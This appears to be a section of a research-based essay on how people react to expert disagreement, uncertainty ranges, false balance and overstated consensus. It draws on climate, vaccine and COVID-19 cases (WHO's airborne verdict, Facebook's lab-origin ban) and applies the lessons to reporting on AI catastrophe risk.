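Psychologists call it *conflict aversion* when people prefer sources that agree on a vague estimate to sources that give precise but conflicting estimates. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found this preference in three studies and also found that people thought conflicting sources were less credible.

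Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery that had inherited two collections of 20 works, some of them possibly forged. Two experts had examined each collection. In one version of the choice, one pair agreed that between 8 and 12 of their 20 works were genuine. The other pair disagreed, with one expert counting 8 genuine works and the other counting 12. Participants said which pair they would hire again. In 65% of all choices of this kind, they picked the pair who agreed. When they saw the experts' verdicts on each work instead of a summary, the figure was 57%.

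The preference can be reasonable even though both pairs give the gallery the same range, 8 to 12. Two experts who say "8 to 12" can both be right, but if one says 8 and the other says 12, at least one of them is wrong, which is a fair reason to hesitate before hiring them again. Smithson's explanations for conflict aversion are similar. Conflict makes people suspect that the sources are unreliable, and it forces them to disagree with at least one.

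Conflict aversion may matter less for news about catastrophes than the gallery example implies. In the 1999 studies, people's preferences split almost evenly when the possible outcome was bad rather than good, although they still found the conflicting sources less credible.

The preference also seems to depend on seeing the two options side by side. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) used a similar design in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, with a certain payment of $5 and an uncertain prize of $5 to $120. In the first study, people were as willing to gamble when two sources put the chance of winning at 25% and 75% as when they heard that it lay somewhere between those figures. They strongly avoided conflict only when they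 had to choose between a gamble with conflicting odds and one with vague odds. Someone reading a single article has no vaguer version to compare it with, which may be why Schneider's participants treated disagreement and missing data alike.

Baillon et al. (2012) found that when sources conflict, people also give extra weight to those that express certainty. A writer who flatly calls extinction from AI a myth might therefore sway readers more than a researcher who offers a range of estimates, regardless of who has the better evidence.

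### Numbers cost less trust than words

A writer can convey some of the same uncertainty by giving a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people each read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone in the unemployment groups read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were out of work. One group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

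Across the three subjects, people who saw only the figure rated their trust in it at 4.52 out of 7. This rating was 4.31 with the range, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the writers of the report was 4.55 with the figure alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal statement.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and found that ranges lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment: with the rate alone, with the rate given as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians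 about as much as other readers did.

These results are encouraging for statisticians, but they apply less well to contested risks. The figures described the present or the past, and the range usually came with an agreed best estimate. In one experiment, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, with or without a central figure of 116,000. The range reduced trust in the numbers only when the central figure was missing. Experts who disagree about a catastrophe may have no central figure to offer, and averaging their forecasts to get one could make readers think the experts agree on it.

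The width of the range also made little difference to people's judgments. In another experiment, participants who saw a range half as wide as the original rated the unemployment figure about as uncertain as those who saw one twice as wide. Without knowing how large an error is normal for such figures, they may have had no way to judge whether a range was wide. A writer describing a disputed forecast would probably have to explain that the experts' estimates differ widely, because readers might not see this from the numbers.

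### The same admission can raise or lower trust

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty when the evidence agrees with what they already think. They first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read that mRNA vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. About half of them also read that this evidence was uncertain and why.

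Hearing that evidence was uncertain made people trust it less if it fitted their existing beliefs and more if it went against them. For example, people who doubted that vaccines were safe put more trust in a report of no link if it mentioned uncertainty. The researchers found no clear pattern among participants who read that there was a link, possibly because too few of those participants held strong views.

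A second experiment, with 1,001 Americans, used contrasting statements about whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900. This time the pattern appeared with both statements. Among people who read about uncertainty, trust no longer depended on their prior beliefs. A statement of uncertainty may let both sides think they could still be right, which would make unwelcome evidence easier to accept and welcome evidence less satisfying.

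People who thought vaccines were safe were more inclined to suspect a link with Bell's palsy if they had read that the evidence against a link was uncertain, even though they trusted that version of the message less. The changes in belief were small, and Dries and colleagues found no sign that reading about the uncertainty drove the two sides further apart.

Other experiments have had different results. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily (2015) in which reports of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents more opposed. Nan and Daily's results may differ from Dries's because their participants read about a dispute and could take a side in it, while Dries's read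 about evidence that was uncertain for everyone.

If Dries's pattern extends to AI, people who already worry about extinction would trust a reassuring article more if the writer admitted some doubt, while people who already dismiss the risk would trust it less. An experimenter who averaged the two groups might wrongly conclude that the admission made no difference.

### What people think lies behind a dispute

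People who are told only that experts disagree have to guess why. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues describe a traditional view, which they trace to the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, that agreement is part of what makes people experts. On this view, a dispute suggests that somebody is incompetent. That works well for plumbers and pilots, whose mistakes soon show, but badly for people forecasting something that has never happened, because there may be no results to settle who is right.

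Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, sorted 17 possible reasons for scientific disputes into three groups: scientists' competence and choice of methods, their interests and values, and the complexity and uncertainty of the subject. In *Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2017), 453 Americans rated five explanations. They considered competence and methods the most likely reasons, and interests and values the least likely, but on average they found all five plausible. They also did not distinguish competence from methods, or interests from values.

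That blurring could matter in a dispute about AI. A researcher who studies how present systems behave and one who reasons about future systems may disagree because their methods differ, but a listener who does not separate methods from competence may conclude that one of them is incompetent. Similarly, one expert may give more weight to future generations than another, and a listener who does not separate values from interests may suspect that somebody paid for that view.

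People's explanations for expert disagreement also vary with their education and how much they think they know. In an online survey about disputes over 56 forecasts, on subjects from crime to climate change, Americans with little education or little self-reported knowledge were the most likely to blame incompetence. People who said they knew more about a subject tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated, and those who did best on tests of reasoning, were the most likely to blame the complexity and randomness of the events being forecast. The survey can't show which explanation was right for a given dispute, and experts are sometimes biased. But it suggests that when a writer reports a disagreement without explaining it, readers will come away with very different ideas of the experts.

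The effect of disagreement also depends on who disagrees. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the Australian public. Everyone read an article in which a scientist made a claim and someone else disagreed. The researchers varied whether the dissenter had expertise in the subject and whether they had a vested interest in the outcome. In all three groups, people trusted the scientist more and found the claim more believable when the dissenter lacked expertise.

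Participants mostly ignored vested interests. Only the students took them into account, and only when judging the claim, not the scientist. The three groups were small, so the experiments could easily have missed modest effects. Still, the results suggest that readers will consider a dissenter's qualifications if told about them, but that just disclosing a financial interest may not be enough to make people discount an opinion. In arguments about AI, a company may gain from its warnings or its reassurances, so a writer would need to explain how the interest could affect the claim.

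### When most experts agree but some do not

Researchers have mostly studied expert agreement through *consensus messages*, which tell people what share of experts accept a claim. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but their belief in the claim itself by only about an eighth of one.

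Some of those messages report near-unanimity, such as the 97% figure for climate scientists. Smaller majorities should persuade less. Chinn, Lane and Hart (*In consensus we trust?*, 2018) varied the reported level of agreement and found that higher levels made the science seem more certain. On non-political issues, people who saw the science as more certain also agreed with it more.

Gustafson and Rice describe a 2014 study in which Aklin and Urpelainen told Americans that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy only among people who already had high trust in scientists, and reduced it among people with low trust. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near-unanimity may have looked like collusion to people with low trust. The experiments did not test that explanation, but if it is right, admitting that a minority dissents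 could make an expert majority more believable to the people most suspicious of it.

A more recent experiment asked about expanding nuclear power, which 65% of scientists supported. About 1,630 Americans guessed the level of support among scientists, their own political party or the opposing party, then saw the actual figure and guessed again. Those who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses by about 9 percentage points more than those who saw a party's figure. More conservative participants changed their guesses less.

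The researchers also reported something resembling a backfire. People whose guesses about scientists rose more ended up with less trust in science and a less favourable view of nuclear power. But only people who started with low guesses could raise them substantially, and those people may already have disliked nuclear power or distrusted scientists. The researchers measured attitudes only after the message, so they could not tell whether anyone's attitude had worsened. They also had no comparison group that saw no figure. The experiment shows that people can learn that most but not all scientists hold a view, but it is poor evidence that learning this turns people against that view.

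The researchers described another result as similar to a backfire. People who saw their own party's figure revised their guesses downward relative to people who saw the opposing party's. This may only mean that they had overestimated their party's support. Someone who guesses 70% and then reads 60% should come down by 10 points. The effect of such a figure depends on what people believed beforehand. Telling the public that 65% of experts hold a view would raise the estimates of people who had assumed an even split and lower the estimates of people who had assumed near-unanimity, bringing both groups closer to the truth.

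### When is lower trust a mistake?

Trust is useful only when it goes to claims that deserve it, but in most of these experiments the researchers treat it as something to protect. The COVID-19 figure in Schneider's first experiment was uncertain when participants read it, partly because limited testing made infections hard to count. Participants who relied on the figure less after learning it was uncertain were being sensible.

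In Schneider's third experiment, people who read that the evidence was of high quality trusted the fatality figure about as much as people who read nothing about its quality. People who read only that the quality was low trusted the figure about a third of a standard deviation less than those who read nothing. Schneider and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people assume scientific-sounding information rests on good evidence unless told otherwise. If so, when a writer leaves out an expert dispute, readers will assume the evidence is better than it is.

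People can also overreact. Other participants read that the evidence might be of high or low quality and that nobody knew which. They trusted the figure about as little as people who were told the quality was low. In a related error, participants in van der Bles's experiment responded only weakly to wider ranges, which suggests that people respond more to the mention of uncertainty than to its size.

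A general loss of trust would be harder to justify than doubt about one disputed claim. Van der Bles and colleagues tested for such a loss in two experiments by asking people how much they trusted journalists and government statistics in general. That trust did not fall significantly, however the researchers expressed the uncertainty. This is reassuring, although reading one article about unemployment or migration is a milder test than hearing experts argue in public for years.

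When experts disagree about a risk, people can trust a particular estimate less and still come to think the danger is greater. Suppose a reader knows of one expert who gives a disaster a 10% chance, then learns that two equally qualified experts put it at 1% and 40%. She should now trust the 10% figure less. But if she gives the three experts equal weight, her own estimate should rise to (10 + 1 + 40) ÷ 3 = 17%. An experimenter who asked only how much she trusted the 10% figure would record the drop in trust and miss the rise in her estimate. If she dismissed the disaster because of the dispute, she would be lowering her estimate when she should raise it.

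## When is giving both sides misleading, and when is it accurate?

Giving two sides equal weight is misleading when the evidence or expert opinion heavily favours one side, and accurate when experts are about evenly divided. In experiments, a single dissenting comment makes people underestimate how much experts agree when most are on one side, but has little effect on people's view of a question that divides experts. This is harder to judge for a contested risk claim, because experts who give a range of probabilities can't easily be sorted into two sides.

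### Where the idea of false balance came from

A reporter who lacks the time or training to check a scientific claim can quote one person who makes it and another who denies it. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, argued that this habit had distorted American coverage of global warming. In a random sample of 636 news stories published by four leading newspapers between 1988 and 2002, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of those, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science.

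In 1988 and 1989 most climate stories emphasised human causes. Balanced accounts became the norm only in 1990, as the subject became political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff also describe a leaked 1998 plan in which industry opponents of climate policy proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations, and measure success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters always quote a second side, an interest group can create a controversy by funding that side.

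Newspapers have changed since the 2004 paper, which people still cite as evidence about current coverage. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reported the scientific consensus accurately and fewer than 6% were falsely balanced. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials.

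To prove that an article is falsely balanced, a critic has to show that expert opinion is lopsided on the exact claim in dispute. Boykoff and Boykoff could do this for the causes of warming, but they also made the same criticism of stories about what to do about it. They found that 78% of those stories gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones, and they considered this a distortion because, in their view, scientists had reached "general consensus that immediate and mandatory actions are necessary".

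The journalist John Fleck objected in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) that this confuses what science has found with what people should do about it. He noted that Maxwell Boykoff had since drawn the same distinction, writing that scientists agree on the human contribution but that whether climate change is a "serious threat" is a judgement call. The 2004 paper did cite a declaration urging countries to act immediately, which came from a 1990 conference where more than 700 scientists had reviewed the evidence. The declaration is good evidence of what many climate scientists wanted, but people can't work out from atmospheric science alone how much they should give up now to prevent harm later. Reporters who quoted both sides on policy were therefore not necessarily misleading anyone.

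### What happens when readers know the count

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether readers discount a lone dissenter when they know how many experts are on each side. Each of 393 Americans saw one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. The panel strongly supported two of the statements and was divided on the other two.

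| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

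Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two short comments, and knew that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from an economist who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 other economists would agree with the statement.

The percentages are enough to estimate the chance that two random members share an opinion, meaning that both agree, both are uncertain or both disagree. The chance is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87 for the carbon tax and about 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36² ≈ 0.35 for the minimum wage. The comments give no reason to change either figure.

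When Koehler combined the three answers, the comments considerably lowered perceived agreement on the two statements with strong support, but had very little effect on the two that divided the panel. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the well-supported statements to guide government policy. Perceived agreement was about the same whether the percentages came before or after the comments. For the prediction about 20 further economists alone, the effect was too weak to rule out chance. Perhaps the comments gave people an impression of conflict but affected their ability to read a table less.

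Koehler had found a similar effect with films. Participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Those who also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them, but their estimates were reliably less accurate in only one of the three experiments. The effect was largest in the experiment where participants were required to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip the reviews. News audiences may pay more attention to a quoted argument than to numbers, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

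Koehler suggests several explanations, though his experiments cannot distinguish between them. People may forget that the dissenter was chosen because she dissents. Seeing two comments may make them imagine two camps of similar size, or the conflict may make them feel less certain about everything.

Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, found the same pattern on a different subject. They told 254 people that experts either largely agreed or largely disagreed about minimisation, an interrogation tactic in which police play down the seriousness of a crime. Reading two opposing arguments made people think experts agreed less, especially if they had been told that experts largely agreed. It also reduced support for letting experts testify about the tactic.

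These results are reassuring for anyone reporting a real dispute, because quoting both sides did little to distort people's view of it. But people who had just read that economists were split 38 to 36 already thought agreement was low, so the comments could not have lowered their estimate much further.

### Do weight-of-evidence statements help?

The usual remedy is a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which tells the audience what most experts think or what most of the evidence supports. A reporter can quote a dissenter and add that few specialists share that view. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have recommended something similar. In Koehler's experiments, even exact percentages did not fully cancel the effect of the comments, but he did not test how much worse people would have done without the percentages.

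*When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading contrarian views made people think that experts agreed less, even when a mainstream view appeared alongside them and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016) found a more limited benefit. Describing how experts were divided between two competing claims removed only some of the extra uncertainty that people felt after reading both.

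The wording of the contrarian views also matters. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), an account of Imundo and Rapp's research, gives "climate change is not a problem" as an example. This combines a scientific claim with a judgement about how much the consequences matter, much as Boykoff and Boykoff did from the other side. A statement that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming addresses only the scientific claim.

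Television producers could convey the weight of evidence through their choice of guests. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 German students. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which a guest questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities. The panel had either three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, or five supporters and one opponent.

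In all three experiments, watching the discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to get it. A supporter who answered the opponent's arguments reduced the damage. Having five supporters against one opponent did not reliably help, even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke. Perhaps viewers assumed that a producer had chosen how many guests each side had, and so did not take the imbalance as evidence of what scientists in general believed.

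Warning people about false balance worked better. In two of the experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of it, and the discussion then did less damage to their confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to get it. They read that media reports can be falsely balanced, but not whether the coming discussion was. Schmid and colleagues consider this generality an advantage because a broadcaster could show the same text before many programmes, but it would be a drawback before a debate on a contested risk claim. Viewers might decide that whichever side they found less plausible was the fringe, and dismiss a view that many qualified people hold. The experiments tested the warning only on a lopsided question, where greater resistance to the dissenter counted as success.

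### Can an audience be misled while reasoning well?

*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, argues that people who are misled by false balance may be reasoning sensibly. Its main example is a 2018 debate on BBC Radio Cambridgeshire about whether climate change is real. Most listeners cannot assess climate data, so they rely on *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how strong the other evidence is. By inviting a man who denied climate change to debate the question, the BBC implied that he was credible and that the evidence was divided. Listeners who suspended judgement were therefore being reasonable. On this argument, the broadcaster deserves most of the blame because it could have foreseen that they would do so.

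The article also argues that the damage is hard to undo, because refuting a guest's arguments does not take away the credibility he gained by being invited. Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for a familiar subject where the true level of agreement is easy to state.

The argument applies only when the evidence is lopsided. In another of the article's examples, two art historians disagree about whether a painting is by a famous artist, and its owner is right to suspend judgement because she has no reason to trust one more than the other. A newspaper reader who learns of a similar dispute would also suspend judgement, but she would be misled if the newspaper left out that one historian had used a method nearly all other art historians reject. Since the reader cannot tell whether the two historians are equally credible, the reporter has to find out.

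Suspending judgement is also less useful for risks than for paintings. A painting's owner can wait for another opinion, but someone deciding whether to pay for precautions against a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, and being told that experts disagree does not provide one.

### The reverse error

A reporter trying to avoid false balance can overstate consensus instead. Calling a contested risk claim a myth does this by implying that no serious disagreement exists. People would probably believe such a report, because accurate consensus messages raise their estimates of expert agreement. Readers who cannot check an exaggerated message would have little reason to react to it differently.

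Overstating disagreement among experts can mislead readers about as much as overstating agreement. Suppose 95 of 100 experts accept a claim, and a falsely balanced article leads a reader to guess 50. Her guess is 45 too low. If only 55 of 100 accept another claim, and an article saying that "experts agree" leads her to guess 95, her guess is 40 too high.

False balance and overstated agreement affect a reader differently. After a falsely balanced article, she treats a settled question as open and may put off something worth doing, such as vaccinating a child, but she has seen both positions and can look into them. After an article that overstates agreement, she treats an open question as closed. She doesn't know that there is another view to look for, so she is less likely to find out if the majority is wrong. Which error is worse depends on the question. False balance is the greater danger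 for a vaccine with a long safety record, while a false report of agreement about a possible catastrophe that nobody has observed could lead people to neglect cheap precautions.

### Four experts and no natural sides

Koehler could count how many economists agreed or disagreed with a statement, but experts on a contested risk usually give probabilities. Suppose four equally qualified experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 6%, halfway between the two middle estimates. The mean is (1 + 2 + 10 + 40) ÷ 4 = 13.25%, more than twice as high, because the 40% estimate pulls it up.

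When every expert considers a disaster unlikely but none calls it impossible, a reporter could truthfully write either fact. To count experts "for" and "against" the claim that the disaster is a real risk, she has to decide how high a probability estimate must be to count as "for".

| Lowest estimate that counts as "for" | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
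| 20% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 |

The same four opinions can look like unanimous alarm, an even split or unanimous reassurance, depending on how high a probability must be to count as a "real risk". A critic who sets the threshold at 20% would accuse a debate with one speaker on each side of false balance, while a critic who sets it at 5% would call the debate fair.

If the producer invited the experts with the lowest and highest estimates, such a debate would also leave out the two middle estimates. Viewers who settled halfway between 1% and 40% would arrive at 20.5%, which is higher than three of the four experts' estimates. If she invited the two middle experts instead, viewers who did the same would arrive at 6%, but they wouldn't learn that one expert puts the chance of disaster at 40%.

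The threshold need not be arbitrary if the question is about a particular decision. Under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, early work is worth doing once the probability of the disaster passes a threshold that depends on the cost of the work and how much loss it would prevent. If that threshold is 0.5%, all four estimates justify the work, even though the highest is 40 times the lowest. Reporting that the experts are divided would then mislead readers about the decision, although the experts do disagree about the probability. If the work cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 5% and the experts would split evenly. People who disagree about the costs or the stakes will also disagree about the threshold, so a reporter who uses one has to say where it came from.

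### Who counts as an expert?

A reporter has to decide which experts to include before weighing their opinions. In the example, leaving out the expert who says 40% lowers the mean estimate from 13.25% to 4.3%, and leaving out the one who says 1% raises it to 17.3%.

For the causes of climate change, the choice is fairly easy. The 97% figure refers to scientists who publish climate research, whatever they conclude. That criterion excludes many people whom campaigners have presented as dissenting experts. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

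It is hard to say who counts as an expert on catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers who build AI systems know how those systems work, but forecasting a catastrophe also requires knowledge of matters such as computer security and how governments would respond. People who specialise in AI risk have thought more about the question, but many of them probably chose the field because they already considered the danger serious. People who stayed at AI companies may have stayed because they considered the danger acceptable, and their employers have money at stake. A reporter who surveys only one of these groups could find a clear majority that disappears when she includes the others.

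## What happens when a myth verdict turns out to be wrong or premature?

A myth verdict that turns out to be wrong leaves readers with a false belief, and withdrawing it probably reduces trust in the institution somewhat. In the closest experiments, trust falls fairly little, but it falls more when the original message sounded certain. Mistaken warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities issued one verdict that was wrong and another that was premature.

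### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

In late March 2020 a graphic spread on social media that read, according to the Philippine news site Rappler, "COVID-19 is confirmed as airborne and remain 8 hrs in air!" It also said that everyone had to wear a mask everywhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) replied with a tweet that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". The attached picture, *FACT CHECK* (2020), said that the virus spread mainly in droplets "too heavy to hang in the air". WHO's press release of 29 March, *Fact Check*, called the airborne message "INCORRECT".

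Parts of the graphic deserved correction. Nobody had confirmed airborne spread, and VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, found no mention in WHO's releases of a study proving that the virus could stay in the air for eight hours. WHO could have rejected those two details and left the main question open. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief from WHO with the same date, was more careful. It reported that, according to "current evidence", the virus spread "primarily" through respiratory droplets and contact, which left room for the other routes that "NOT" ruled out.

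In the picture, WHO told the public that the droplets "quickly fall on floors or surfaces", which denies airborne spread in the everyday sense as well as the technical one. WHO's defenders could say that it meant only the technical sense, which specialists traditionally reserved for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances in small particles called droplet nuclei. The brief distinguished these from respiratory droplets, which are larger than 5 to 10 micrometres across. In the release, WHO advised people to keep a metre apart, disinfect surfaces, wash their hands and avoid touching their faces. It did not mention ventilation, an obvious precaution against a virus that lingers in indoor air.

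Journalists repeated the verdict with varying confidence. International Business Times' *COVID-19 Fact Check* presented the airborne claim as a "coronavirus myth". In early April PolitiFact rated a Facebook post about airborne spread "False", while acknowledging that preliminary studies suggested the virus might be "more 'airborne' than initially believed". The Quint (2020), an Indian news site, had written on 23 March that verifying aerosol transmission as fact would require more evidence. That was accurate at the time, and later discoveries did not make it wrong.

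VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2020), published in April, listed the Philippine president's statement that the virus was airborne as one of two "inaccurate claims". When he repeated it in October, VERA Files wrote only that it "lacks context".

WHO was slow to change its position. In July 2020 it still said that airborne spread through talking and coughing "has not been demonstrated", which was at least a claim about the evidence rather than about the virus. Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, reports that WHO quietly edited its website on 23 December 2021 to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling particles at short range. The new text also said this could happen from farther away in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms, because aerosols can stay suspended in the air. Sandman (2022), in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge*,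 goes further than WHO and describes transmission as mostly by aerosol.

May Chu, an epidemiologist, told Nature that WHO tends to be conservative to avoid publishing information that later proves incorrect. That is as good a reason to wait before announcing that a virus is not airborne as it is to wait before announcing that it is.

### "Man-made or manufactured"

The claim that the virus came from a laboratory met a similar response. In February 2020, 27 scientists writing in The Lancet condemned "conspiracy theories" suggesting that the virus did not have a natural origin. The technology site Lowyat later wrote that people had long dismissed the claim as a "baseless conspiracy theory".

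"Laboratory origin" covers at least two claims. One is that scientists engineered the virus, and the other is that researchers collected or grew a natural virus and somebody caught it by accident. Scientists can look for signs of engineering in the virus's genes, but an accident with a natural virus would not necessarily leave any, so evidence against the first claim does little to refute the second. An accident could also happen without a conspiracy, although hiding it might require one.

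Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured", then lifted the ban 15 weeks later. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post with later additions, records both decisions. On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added a list of "debunked" claims to those it would remove, including this one and the claim that vaccines cause autism. It warned that it might remove groups and accounts that repeatedly shared such claims. On 26 May, it stopped removing the claim about the virus, citing "ongoing investigations" into its origin. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that President Biden had just ordered aides to look for answers.

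Rosen's post does not mention a laboratory accident, but AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the policy as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory". If professional reporters treated "man-made" and "emerged from a laboratory" as the same claim, many Facebook users probably did too, and would have understood "debunked" as applying to both.

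The origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled. In June 2025 an expert group advising WHO reported that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared information it had requested. Dismissing a laboratory accident was therefore premature, though the dismissal might still turn out to be right, whereas the verdict that COVID-19 was not airborne was wrong. Facebook's reversal was not evidence that somebody had made the virus, and a reader who took it as an admission would have replaced one overconfident belief with another.

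### When later news contradicts a confident message

The two cases cannot show how much a reversal reduces trust, because too much else was happening at the time. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested something similar in November 2020, before people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. The researchers asked 328 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was "60% effective". The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

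Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get the vaccine. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the certain announcement. The range reduced the damage even though it was also wrong, since 40% lay outside it.

Besides giving a different range, the confident representative promised that the government "will be able to" lift restrictions, while the other said that it "may be able to". Participants may have been reacting to a broken promise as well as a wrong number.

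In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns told 2,165 people in the United Kingdom in December 2020 how effective or how safe an imaginary vaccine was. They kept the estimate the same and varied only whether a range came with it. Later in the survey, participants read that the vaccine had performed worse, at the pessimistic end of the range. Among those who read about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to get the vaccine after the update than people who had seen a single figure. The result for safety was similar but could have been chance. The range mostly did not improve people's opinion of the vaccine after the update. The range seems to have worked by making the bad news less surprising, since people who had seen it more often said the vaccine had performed as expected.

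Admitting uncertainty had done almost no harm at the outset in either experiment. Kreps and Kriner (2020), however, found a short-term advantage to downplaying it in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, which reports five experiments on COVID-19 forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Downplaying uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies at first, but revised forecasts could shrink that gain or reduce trust in science.

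### When a publisher withdraws its own claim

Withdrawing a myth verdict is more like retracting a news story than revising a vaccine estimate, which can be too high without anyone having made a mistake. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Participants then saw the CBC retract the story, another person question it, both, or neither.

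The retraction greatly reduced belief that a Canadian had become an executioner. Belief was 63% among people who saw no correction, 53% among those who saw only the outside criticism and 19% among those who saw only the retraction. Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The improvement in belief was more than seven times as large in standard deviations.

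Freitag and colleagues also tested whether an outlet can protect itself by admitting a mistake before others point it out. When participants saw both messages, trust fell by about the same amount whichever came first. An institution that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to stay silent and hope nobody notices, or to edit a web page quietly, as WHO did.

A withdrawn myth verdict might do more damage than this. The CBC had repeated a false story, whereas a myth-buster who is wrong has told people that their true belief was false, and some of them may resent it. The myth-buster may also start with less trust. Stein and Meyersohn, in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, report that readers were more suspicious of journalists who called a claim false than of those who confirmed one. Stein told the psychology news site PsyPost that the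 effect appeared among both liberals and conservatives, but that the research did not cover outlets correcting their own errors.
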